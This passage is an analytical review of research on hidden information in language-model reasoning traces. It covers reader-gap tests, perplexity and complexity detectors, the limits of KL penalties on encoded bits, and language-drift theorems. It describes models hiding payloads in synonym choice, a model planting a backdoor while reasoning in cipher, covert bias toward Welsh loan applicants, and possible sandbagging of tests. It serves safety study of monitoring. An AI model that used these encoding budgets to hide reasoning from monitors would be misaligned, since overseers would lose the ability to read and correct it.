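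A more realistic test used a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned to reason in a cipher while planting a backdoor in a program. The sentinels had to find the secret input that triggered the backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, possibly because a model reads the output of its own family more easily, or because the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered.

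The measured gap also shrank when the sentinel had more tokens to think with and deciphered more of the coin-flip code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues then trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the traces more useful to the sentinel rather than less useful to the receiver.

### Choosing what to test

The result depends heavily on what the auditor asks the readers to do. In one experiment, the cipher scrambled words but left numbers alone. When the readers had to predict the answer to a mathematics problem, the gap was close to zero because the numbers were enough. When they had to find remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode", the gap rose sharply, so an auditor who tested only the mathematics would have missed the hidden information.

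In another loan experiment, reinforcement learning led a model to favour Welsh applicants by describing them more positively, without mentioning nationality. Both the trained model and an untrained one correctly predicted the loan decision from these summaries about 88% of the time. The summaries helped the untrained model more, so the gap was negative. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues conclude that the signal was public, because any capable model could read it. When they asked for the applicant's nationality instead, neither model could extract it from the summary, and the gap was zero, even though nationality had determined the tone. A zero gap therefore doesn't show that a text is free of information its human readers would want to know about.

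In practice, researchers can measure only the score they get from a reader, not the best score it could achieve. If they prompt the sentinel badly, the gap looks too large, and if they prompt the receiver badly, it looks too small. A receiver that recognizes the test could also perform poorly on purpose. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly, because the receiver would need to guess how much the sentinel had understood. The test also misses hidden messages that the receiver acts on only after the test ends.

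### Does a payload make text less compressible?

Measuring the gap requires two readers and a task. A test that needed only the text would be simpler, and Shportko offers a theoretical argument for one based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given text. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a very short program can print them. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself.

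Shportko considers a text M₁, a hidden payload P and a new text M₂ that keeps the meaning of M₁ while carrying P. His theorem is:

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

K stands for complexity, and n is the combined length of the two texts. The last term is an allowance that grows slowly with length. The argument is that someone who has M₂ can extract the payload and use the shared meaning to reconstruct M₁, so M₂ must contain the information in both. If the payload is unrelated to M₁, their complexities add together, so a payload much larger than the allowance must make the text more complex.

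The proof has a gap. Shportko defines two texts as having the same meaning if a single description exists from which a short program can produce either text. He then assumes that M₂ is enough to recover that description, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. For any two texts, however different, a description containing both would satisfy the definition, and M₂ alone would not be enough to recover the other text.

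The theorem does hold if the recipient can recover the exact original text as well as the payload. But hiding information usually destroys some of the original wording. Suppose a writer would have chosen between "so" and "thus" by tossing a coin, and now chooses according to a secret bit. The secret bit replaces the result of the toss, and both are random, so the text is on average no more complex than before.

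Systems that meet Cachin's condition for perfect security also hide a payload without raising the text's average complexity by the payload's size, because they leave the distribution of the text unchanged. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows how to build such systems for any source in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

### The perplexity test

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so Shportko uses a language model's surprise as a substitute. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the average surprise is two bits and the perplexity is 4. A payload that forces unusual word choices should raise the text's perplexity.

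Shportko used the Binoculars score, which other researchers developed to recognize machine-written text. The score divides the logarithm of a text's perplexity under one model by a similar quantity computed from two related models, which partly corrects for texts that are surprising for ordinary reasons. He shows that differences in this score would track differences in complexity if the model were a nearly perfect compressor, the correction were about the same for both texts, and the texts were equally long.

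He applied the score to 300 passages with hidden messages and to paraphrases of the same passages. The average score was 1.65 before paraphrasing and 1.34 after, a difference that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a million experiments. But the score fell in only 63% of the pairs, and the average fall was about 0.3 standard deviations. A monitor that relied on the score would make many mistakes about individual passages.

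The comparison also doesn't isolate the payload's effect. Shportko compared the encoded passages with their paraphrases, not with the original sentences. A model's paraphrase may be more predictable than the text it replaces whether or not that text hides anything. Separating the two effects would have required paraphrasing passages without hidden messages and measuring how far their scores fell.

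The theorem also cannot predict an effect at this scale. Each passage had one to six sentences, so the payloads were between 3 and 18 bits. For two texts totaling one kilobyte, log₂ n is already 13 bits, and the theorem allows for an unknown multiple of that. Shportko acknowledges that this multiple may be large for real texts, and that using one family of models to encode, decode and paraphrase may overstate how well the method works.

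A payload would be even harder to detect in a long reasoning trace. If 120 hidden bits in 10,000 tokens added to the text's complexity, they would add at most about 0.012 bits of surprise per token. The earlier measurements of QwQ-32B's traces differed by about 0.66 bits per token between the two models used to measure them, over fifty times as much. Detecting the payload would therefore require a very precise measurement of surprise in the model's normal traces, and a model that learned during training to hide information might never have produced any.

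## How much hidden information does a KL penalty prevent?

Hidden information is hard to detect partly because nobody knows how the model would have written without it. During training, developers can at least compare the model with the one they started from, and many already use a KL penalty, which discourages the new model from moving away from the starting one. They adopted it to limit a different problem, in which a model trained hard on an imperfect reward can slip into repeated text, stray symbols or a mixture of languages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most training from human feedback still uses the penalty.

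The KL penalty also applies to hidden messages, and information theory gives a minimum penalty for each hidden bit. At the settings one leading developer has published, that minimum is very small.

### The objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty, training looks for the model π with the highest value of:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is everything the model writes in reply (including its trace), and r is the reward. The reference model π_ref stays frozen, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it.

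To estimate the divergence, a program has the model in training write a reply, looks up each token's probability under that model and the reference model, and adds up the differences between the log probabilities. If the model in training had a 100% chance of writing "so" and the reference model had a 50% chance, that token adds one bit, or 0.69 nats. A token that the reference model would write once in a million times can add 20 bits.

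Lambert derives the optimum of this objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. J equals a constant minus β · D(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

In other words, the optimal model reweights the reference model's replies by reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model is right once in 1,000 attempts. With β = 0.1, the optimal model's odds of a correct answer are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the reference model's, and it is right 96% of the time. With β = 1, its odds are only 2.7 times the reference model's, and it is still wrong more than 99% of the time.

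Under π*, replies with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies from the reference model. If the reference model's choice between "so" and "thus" is unrelated to whether it answers correctly, π* makes that choice in the same way, so it contains no new code. It gives the right answers directly, in the reference model's usual prose. But the formula assumes that a model can produce any distribution. A real model may need to pass information through its trace to get from the prompt to the answer, and then a code can raise its reward.

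### The dispute over synonyms

*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes a case in which a system has to pass a clue to its own later steps. Ray expected the KL penalty to push any useful signal into the "null space" of language, the choices between equivalent phrases, where it would go unpenalized.

A commenter objected that information can't be hidden anywhere without being penalized, because the penalty also applies to a new preference between synonyms. Ray agreed that any change to the distribution changes the KL divergence, but argued more narrowly that hiding information adds the least divergence where the reference model is already uncertain. Ray argued that training will push signals there, and that the extra divergence will be hard to tell apart from the divergence that comes with getting better at the task.

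The commenter expected the opposite effect. Language models learn grammar quickly and almost perfectly, but their predictions about ideas are much less certain, so a KL penalty should penalize odd grammar more than changes in what a trace says. The commenter therefore expected useful information to tend to appear in the content, where people can read it.

Ray replied that experiments would settle the matter better than argument, and the post proposes one in which researchers give a model a clue, remove it, and measure how much of an advantage the model keeps at different values of β. Part of the dispute, though, can be settled mathematically.

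### What one hidden bit costs

Let M be a message that the prompt contains or determines, such as the result of a coin toss, and let T be the trace. Suppose that the reference model would write in the same way whatever the message, with probabilities Q(t). The trained model writes trace t with probability P(t | m) when the message is m, and with probability P(t) on average over all messages. For any trace and message:

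log [P(t | m) / Q(t)] = log [P(t | m) / P(t)] + log [P(t) / Q(t)]

Averaging both sides over the messages and the model's own traces gives an identity that information theorists call the golden formula:

average D(P(T | M) ‖ Q) = I(M; T) + D(P(T) ‖ Q)

The left side is the KL divergence that the penalty applies to. On the right, the first term is the mutual information between message and trace, and the second is how far the model's text, pooled across messages, diverges from the reference model's. Because the second term can't be negative, each bit of information the trace carries about the message requires at least one bit of KL divergence, whatever code the model uses.

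This table uses the choice between "so" and "thus" to show how the two terms add up. The message in each row is one fair coin toss.

| How the model signals the toss | Reference model's habit | Bits carried | Divergence of pooled text | Total KL in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "So" for heads, "thus" for tails | Each half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but right only nine times in ten | Each half the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
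| "So" for heads, "thus" for tails | "So" nine times in ten | 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| One of two invented symbols | Each once in a million times | 1 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Ray was therefore wrong that hiding information in synonym choices incurs no KL penalty, but right that it incurs the least. The penalty is at its minimum, one bit of KL per hidden bit, when the pooled text matches the reference model's, and there is most room for this where the reference model is uncertain which word comes next. Hiding the same bit in the invented symbols incurs twenty times the penalty. A KL penalty thus deters visible gibberish much more strongly than a code in ordinary-looking prose, and if a model gains enough from passing information along, the penalty favours the code in prose, which is harder to see.

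The commenter also had a point, because the identity holds only if the reference model would write the same way whatever the message, and often it wouldn't. Suppose a prompt contains a ten-bit clue, and the reference model states the clue openly in half of its traces and in the other half writes text that doesn't depend on the clue. A model that always states the clue adds only one bit of divergence, although its trace carries all ten bits. A model that never states the clue but encodes it in the wording adds at least eleven bits, one for leaving the statement out and ten for the code. When the reference model tends to be open, the penalty is therefore lower for stating information openly than for encoding it.

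The condition is easiest to check with prompts that differ only in the message, such as the result of the coin toss. It can also hold when a model has to work out the message. If the reference model can't find the winning move in a chess position, it may write much the same commentary whichever move wins. If a trained model finds the move and signals it in the commentary, the KL penalty then applies to that signal as it would to any other.

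### The price in reward

One bit is 0.69 nats, so each bit reduces the reward by 0.69 × β. If the maximum reward is 1, the penalty cancels it entirely after 1 / (0.69 × β) bits.

| β | Cost of one bit | Cost of 1,000 bits | Bits that use up a reward of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.69 | 1,443 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 6.9 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 69 | 14 |

The last column is also an upper limit on what a model can hide if training raised its score on the objective above the reference model's. The reference model has no KL penalty because its divergence from itself is zero. The trained model must therefore have gained more reward than its KL penalty, and that gain can't exceed 1, so the penalty must be below 1. As long as the reference model's text doesn't vary with the message, the average trace can carry no more than 14 bits about the message at β = 0.1, or 1,443 bits at β =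 0.001.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports a β of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used this value for R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and for the first reinforcement learning stage of its successor R1. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives the same value for an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model.

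With that penalty, a model could hide 1,000 bits in a trace and still gain reward overall if those bits turned a wrong answer into a right one. The 120 bits that might survive paraphrasing in a trace of 10,000 tokens, going by Roger and Greenblatt's tests, would reduce the reward by 0.08. The limit of 1,443 bits is still well below the 12,400 bits of entropy estimated for a QwQ-32B trace of that length, so even this weak penalty would rule out most of the hidden information the text could carry. But 1,443 bits is 180 letters at one byte each, enough for a hint, a password or the running total of a calculation.

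The effective penalty for a hidden bit was probably even smaller in DeepSeek's training. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples 16 replies to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This increases the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to 2 if half of the replies are correct, and to about 4 if only one in 16 is correct. The KL penalty doesn't grow with the gap, so the penalty for a hidden bit is a half or a quarter as large relative to the reward for a correct answer.

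GRPO also adds the penalty directly to the training loss, whereas an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token. DeepSeek's researchers point out that PPO's penalties accumulate over a reply, which may discourage long reasoning. The figures in the table apply to an objective that penalizes the whole reply, and for GRPO they are better read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

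The KL penalty applies to acting on a code as well as writing it. In the simplest version of Ray's scenario, a prompt reveals a fair coin toss and the model begins a sentence with "so" or "thus". It then loses access to the toss and must name the result for a reward of 1. Without a code it succeeds half the time, so a perfect code raises the expected reward by 0.5. The code adds two bits of divergence, one for the choice of word and another for the answer, which the reference model would have guessed without using the word.

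At β = 0.1, the penalty for those two bits is 0.14, much less than the reward the model gains from the code. At any β below 0.5, the model still gains from at least a weak version of the code, in which it leans slightly towards the right word and then slightly towards the matching answer. At 0.5 or above, the penalty outweighs the gain for every version. DeepSeek's β is 500 times too low to prevent the code in this example. Longer messages are easier to deter. If a model earns the reward only by recovering every bit of a message, and is penalized for both writing and using each bit, then at β = 0.1 the penalty exceeds the reward for messages of more than about seven bits.

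The KL penalty matters most when training also discourages openness. In the ten-bit clue example, hiding the clue adds ten more bits of KL divergence than stating it, and using the code adds about ten more. At β = 0.1, the penalty for these 20 bits is 1.4, more than any correct answer could earn. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.014, so a small deduction for mentioning the clue would make hiding it score higher.

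### A reference model that moves

All of these limits are relative to the reference model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training. According to the supplement, a model can diverge far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

Each time the reference model is replaced, the KL penalty stops counting any hidden code the model has already learned. Suppose a model learns in its first 400 steps to write "so" for heads and "thus" for tails. The new reference model has the same habit, so using the code no longer adds to the KL divergence, and the model can use its full KL allowance for another code.

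If the first 400 steps reached the optimum, they would multiply each reply's probability by exp(r/β), before rescaling. The next 400 would multiply it by the same factor again, giving exp(2r/β), which is the optimum for half the original β. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of that length. By the end, the penalty measured against the original base model would be equivalent to a β of about 0.00004, and the limit would rise from 1,443 bits to about 37,500. That is three times the estimated entropy of a 10,000-token QwQ-32B trace, so the penalty would add no restriction beyond the entropy ceiling.

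Real training may fall well short of the optimum in 400 steps, so R1-Zero may not have moved this far. But it did move noticeably, since DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, even with the penalty. The base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, so switching between them may not have added much to the penalty.

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the original reference model throughout, but the penalty will then hold back useful changes as well. Even a fixed reference may already contain a hidden code, because Lambert notes that developers sometimes use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The penalty would not discourage any code that the model learned in that round.

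### Useful reasoning costs the same

A KL penalty discourages better ways of solving problems just as it discourages hidden messages. During training, R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME and came to write words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start. Every such change adds to the divergence from the reference model. If a reference model checks its work in one trace out of 1,000, a model that always does so adds ten bits of divergence, as much as a ten-bit hidden message would. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that habit would cancel 0.69 of the reward for a correct answer.

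It is hard to choose a β that stops codes without also restricting other changes, because the limit (14 bits at β = 0.1) covers everything the model does differently from the reference model, including reasoning that its developers want. If learning to check its work took all 14 bits, the model would have none left for a hidden message or for learning anything else.

For the same reason, developers can't infer the amount of hidden information from the measured divergence. If a trained model's traces diverge from the reference model's by 500 bits on average, they carry at most 500 bits about any message the reference model would not have responded to, but they might carry none. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, trained models to leak secrets from their prompts and argue that the resulting divergence can stay within the normal range for fine-tuning.

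The commenter on *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* suggested looking at where the two models disagree, because differences in ideas would point to better reasoning, while differences in punctuation or synonyms would be suspicious. Developers could then penalize changes to those suspicious tokens more heavily. Ray found the heavier penalty interesting but doubted the comparison, because training on a task shifts all of a model's predictions to some degree, including those about grammar.

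If divergence at synonyms were penalized twice as heavily, a bit hidden in the choice between "so" and "thus" would incur at least two bits' worth of penalty, while one hidden in the choice of example or the order of the steps would still incur one. Signals would therefore tend to move into the meaning, where the extra penalty doesn't apply and paraphrasing can't remove them. The extra penalty would also fall partly on useful reasoning, because the choice of a small word can steer the reasoning.

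The penalty also doesn't stop a trained model from revealing information through habits the reference model already has. If the reference model writes "so" after even totals and "thus" after odd ones, the trained model can keep doing this and reveal one bit about every total without any divergence. Such habits can also come from pretraining. DeepSeek's base model learned from web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models. If it picked up odd regularities from those answers, R1-Zero could have kept them without being penalized.

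### Readers who see only the text

A KL penalty has a large advantage over a monitor that sees only finished text. The training program knows the prompt, so it compares the two models' probabilities given the message and, in the coin example, counts one bit of divergence for every toss. An observer who doesn't know the tosses can measure only the last term of the identity, the divergence of the pooled text, which a good code makes small.

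Research on steganography usually measures how well an observer could detect hidden messages. *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) starts from Cachin's measure but replaces the true distribution of human writing, which is unknown, with a language model's. A low score on this kind of measure shows that an eavesdropper would struggle to notice the messages, but not that the writer has stayed close to the language model on each prompt.

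*Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) analyses a scheme that hides three bits in every token of text written with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Averaged over messages, the divergence from GPT-2 was about 0.7 bits per token, and it can come close to zero where GPT-2's probabilities suit the scheme. (This calculation puts GPT-2's distribution first, whereas a KL penalty would put it second.) If a model learned to encode messages from its prompts this way, with GPT-2 as the reference model, the KL penalty would be at least three bits per token. Even a perfectly secure scheme, which reduces the divergence averaged over messages to zero, would still be penalised for every bit it carried.

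## Can reasoning be kept close to ordinary language without losing performance?

If the reference model writes ordinary prose, a KL penalty also limits how far the trained model's language drifts from it. Many developers have dropped the penalty anyway, mostly to let their models learn faster. Whether they had to give up readable reasoning for performance depends on whether strange text helps a model solve problems.

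### Strange text in released models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The four non-Claude reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to clear prose for the answer. One R1 trace began a chemistry problem in plain English and ended with phrases such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts".

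Reinforcement learning is the likely cause of the illegible text, because DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from, almost never wrote any. Traces became less legible towards the end and on harder questions.

To test whether QwQ needed the strange text, Jose had another model grade the readability of its traces in chunks of about 5,000 characters. He cut each trace where the chunks became hard to read and made QwQ answer immediately from what was left. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. Chunks of 500 characters gave similar results.

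He also had QwQ answer every question 100 times and compared the attempts at each question. The correlation between legibility and success averaged 0.061. A correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in success.

Jose concludes that the strange text probably helps with reasoning, but no more than ordinary language would. QwQ's illegible attempts did not beat its legible ones, as they should have if it had found an efficient private language. He therefore expects that training models to reason legibly would reduce performance only slightly. The Claude models' strong performance with readable traces supports this, though Jose notes that they may have had less reinforcement learning for long reasoning.

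Commenters on Jose's post doubted that the strange words help the model at all. One pointed out that cutting a trace at the first strange passage also removes every readable step after it, so accuracy would fall even if the strange words did nothing. A fairer test would delete only the strange words and then train the model on the cleaned traces. The commenter was 90% confident that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for traces as odd as those of OpenAI's o3, because even capable models struggle to tell which words matter.

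Removing useless words can also lower a model's performance if the model usually produces them. Caleb Biddulph, who coined the term "vestigial reasoning" for tokens that serve no purpose in the trained model, gave the example of a loan-application experiment in which a model's score fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual trace. He attributed the fall to the unfamiliar context.

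Another commenter had trouble reproducing R1's illegibility and found that different grading models gave inconsistent scores. When this commenter gave QwQ complete traces to answer from, the less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared once the commenter adjusted for length.

The near-zero correlation isn't decisive either, because it could hide a benefit if QwQ drifts into gibberish mainly on attempts that are already going badly. So the experiments don't settle whether the strange text does anything, but they give no sign that it works better than ordinary language.

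### Why developers dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an influential variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. It calls the restriction unnecessary because a model learning to write long traces can move far from its starting point. The published comparisons don't test this change. They start from ordinary GRPO, which scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, and add five other changes one at a time to reach 50%. *DAPO* also reports that very long replies often contained gibberish and repetition. To correct these more strongly, it weights every token equally in training, whereas GRPO weights every reply equally.

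Other developers tested the penalty, with mixed results. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Skywork-OR1 team found that the penalty held a seven-billion-parameter model so close to its reference model that AIME scores levelled off. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that it kept traces from growing longer. But the Light-R1 and Logic-RL teams kept the penalty and still reported substantial improvements.

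NVIDIA kept the KL penalty in a long training run on a small model that had already learned from R1's reasoning traces. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that dropping the penalty suits base models that have had no further training, whereas their model could already reason coherently. They found that a small penalty stabilized training and slowed entropy collapse. Their penalty coefficient, β, was 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's, so the reward for a correct answer could offset the penalty on about 14,400 bits of hidden information.

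Even this weak penalty came to dominate training as the model moved away from its reference. Liu and colleagues therefore occasionally replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model, usually when scores fell or stopped improving. The model became 14.7% better at mathematics on average. But as with DeepSeek's resets, each replacement excluded earlier drift from the penalty, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to ordinary language.

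In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger penalties by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its AIME score peaked, then continuing with that best version as the reference. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed a decline in the score. A β of 1 prevented the decline, but the model stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly. This is the most direct evidence here that staying close to a pretrained model hurts performance, but it comes from one model and is reported without figures.

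Huang and colleagues' solution was to add a correct reply from the reference model to each group of replies used in training. Scores kept rising, so preserving a model's earlier ways of solving problems can help performance. However, they didn't measure legibility, and the reference model had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

Recent recipes for open-weight models mostly leave the penalty out:

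| Recipe | KL penalty | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Olmo 3* (2025) | None | Common practice; allows freer updates without destabilizing training |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) | Varies by subject | A weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics |
| *GLM-5* (2026) | None in reasoning training | Faster improvement |
| *Aryabhata 2* (2026) | None | A reference model would not fit in GPU memory |
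| *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) | None in any of five runs | None given |

None of the stated reasons concerns readability. A developer worried about monitoring might weigh the choice differently, especially when memory is the only obstacle.

The recipe in *GLM-5* brings back something similar in its final stage, where the model writes replies and training favours the tokens to which its own earlier checkpoints assign high probability. On average, this has the same effect as a KL penalty with those checkpoints as the reference. This stage is meant to recover skills that the model lost between earlier stages, and it would restore ordinary language only to the extent that the earlier checkpoints still used it.

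### Rewarding a model for drifting

Removing the KL penalty allows a model to drift from its reference but doesn't reward it for drifting. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a post from January 2026, reports experiments that did. The researchers trained two small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, mainly on grade-school mathematics problems. They varied the KL coefficient from −0.1 to 0.1, and negative values rewarded the model for moving away from its reference.

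With negative coefficients, the models often still solved the problems in clear English, then added junk text. One correctly worked out the length of a schedule, then repeated the same two punctuation marks for hundreds of tokens. The researchers saw no sign that the models had learned to hide or compress their reasoning.

A model can earn such a reward most easily by writing junk. Suppose the reward counts divergence over the whole reply and the coefficient is −0.05. A model that always adds a token its reference model would write only once in a million times earns almost 0.7, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Inventing a code that still supports the reasoning would be much harder and would not necessarily earn more. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models would develop useful codes when those codes help them get answers right.

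Whether drift appeared depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.3, models with a coefficient of −0.05 often still wrote fully legible reasoning after two passes through the training problems. At a low temperature, a model rarely writes strange tokens, so training has few chances to reward them.

Training at high sampling temperatures could produce gibberish even without any reward for divergence. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for entropy, models put more and more random words and symbols between otherwise clear steps, while accuracy held steady or rose. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus mostly prevented this. In a longer run on about 64,000 more varied problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced gibberish even without the bonus. The trained model wrote some nonsense even when sampled at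 the normal temperature of 1.

The readable steps still contained all the arithmetic needed for the answer, so the models seemed to have learned to ignore the gibberish. The researchers didn't train on traces with the gibberish removed to confirm this. One commenter expected that in longer runs models would start to use such text by accident, because it is already there. Another had seen strange language appear when a reward pushed a four-billion-parameter model to write longer traces, though the logs no longer exist.

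Turning the temperature down to prevent drift can harm training. Liu and colleagues found that training at a temperature of 0.6 became unstable early on, while 1.2 gave steadier progress and better final scores. But 1.2 is still below the temperatures at which the small models began to write gibberish, so there may be a range in which models train well and their reasoning stays readable.

### How far can drift go?

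Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, attempt to prove that the conflict between readable reasoning and performance is unavoidable. They imagine a fixed distribution P of what people would write in response to each prompt x, covering both the reasoning and the answer. The language drift of a model π is then:

LD(π) = average over prompts of D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

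Nobody can calculate this number, because nobody knows P, but the proofs only require that P exists. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that people and models give every possible text a probability above zero.

By Theorem 1, outcome-based reinforcement learning places no limit on drift. The proof blends the starting model with an imaginary one that writes the reasoning a human would be least likely to write, then always gives the best answer. As the imaginary model's share grows, the expected reward never falls, but drift grows without limit.

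By Theorem 2, drift has a limit, though possibly a very large one, when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples. Imitation training penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the examples. Under the theorem's assumptions, any text that people might write has some chance of being among them. If a model made such text improbable enough, it would therefore do worse on the training objective than it did at the start.

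These theorems describe what training permits, but Sullivan and Koller say they don't predict what it will do. Reinforcement learning may favour solutions close to the starting model when such solutions exist. They hypothesise that drift appears mainly on new kinds of task, where the model can't succeed using what it has already learned.

They tested this with three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained each model five times with DAPO's reinforcement learning method, which has no KL penalty, and five times to imitate worked solutions. Three other small models then read the beginning of each trace, without the question, and guessed the trace's final answer. In the table, a negative difference means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from imitation.

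| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The results fit the hypothesis. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their traces became harder to follow. Even other Llama and Gemma models trained the same way had more trouble following these traces than imitation-trained models had following each other's, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

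With only three models and one dataset, though, the difference might come from something else about Qwen. The drift was also mild. In one Llama trace, for example, "the total cost of the dog is $100" means the price of grooming it. Several traces restate facts from the question before calculating anything, which makes the answer harder to guess from the first half of the trace even if the English is clear.

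Qwen's result is encouraging because reinforcement learning raised its accuracy 16 percentage points above imitation with no loss of legibility. But no run restricted drift, so the experiment can't show how much a restriction would reduce performance.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Theorem 3 addresses that cost directly. For any limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher reward:

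max reward with LD ≤ δ > max reward with LD ≤ ε

The proof relies on a perfect model never giving a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so P gives wrong answers some probability while the perfect model gives them none, which makes the perfect model's drift infinite. Any model whose drift is within a finite limit must therefore be imperfect, and blending it with the perfect model raises both its reward and its drift.

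Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing the most capable models. The theorem is valid, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a model can have infinite drift without writing anything odd. Suppose people solve a problem correctly nine times in ten. A model that wrote the way they do when they are right, but never made their mistakes, would have infinite drift even though its traces were ordinary human reasoning.

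Sullivan and Koller's measure penalizes a model for no longer writing things that people write, including their mistakes. A KL penalty in training normally takes the two distributions in the opposite order, D(π‖P), and penalizes a model for writing things that its reference would not. The table gives the smallest divergence, in bits for the whole trace and answer, that allows a model to reach each error rate.

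| People's errors | Model's errors | Sullivan and Koller's order | Training penalty's order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10 | None | Infinite | 0.15 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| 999 in 1,000 | None | Infinite | 9.97 |

In the first example, a model limited to 1.52 bits loses at most one correct answer in a million. Theorem 3 is false in the order that the training penalty uses. In that order, the model can be perfect once the limit reaches 0.15 bits, so loosening it further gains nothing. About ten bits are enough even for a problem that people solve once in 1,000 attempts. Real training may not find these solutions, but the theorem doesn't show that it can't.

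The distinction is somewhat less clear in the code that developers use. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that GRPO's usual way of estimating the penalty gives a biased gradient. For text sampled from the current model, the average gradient at each token is that of the opposite order, the one Sullivan and Koller use. But the estimate includes only tokens the model wrote, so it can easily miss phrases that the model has almost stopped using. Huang and colleagues found that increasing β greatly reduced the divergence in the order usually used in training, but reduced the other much more slowly. A KL penalty is therefore a poor way to limit drift as Sullivan and Koller define it, and their theorem doesn't reliably predict how much the penalty reduces performance.

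Drift in their sense also combines two different changes:

total drift = drift in the trace + average drift in the answer, given the trace

The proof would work even if all of the drift were in the answer. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but argue that such a change still counts as language drift. They consider a problem that people usually get wrong, so most human traces for it contain incorrect reasoning. They argue that if a model keeps writing those traces but follows them with correct answers, the meaning of the traces must have changed.

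Such a model is a concern for monitoring because its trace would no longer explain its answer. But the words in the trace may still have their usual meanings. The model might have worked out the answer internally and written a trace that played no part in it. That trace would be unfaithful even though its language was normal, so keeping the wording ordinary would not fix the problem.

The argument also leaves out the outcome developers hope for, in which the model writes better reasoning in plain English. A clear, correct proof that almost nobody would have found counts as drift under the paper's definition because people rarely write such proofs, even though it would be perfectly legible. So the theorem can't be used to distinguish a model that has stopped using human language from one that still uses it but makes fewer reasoning mistakes.

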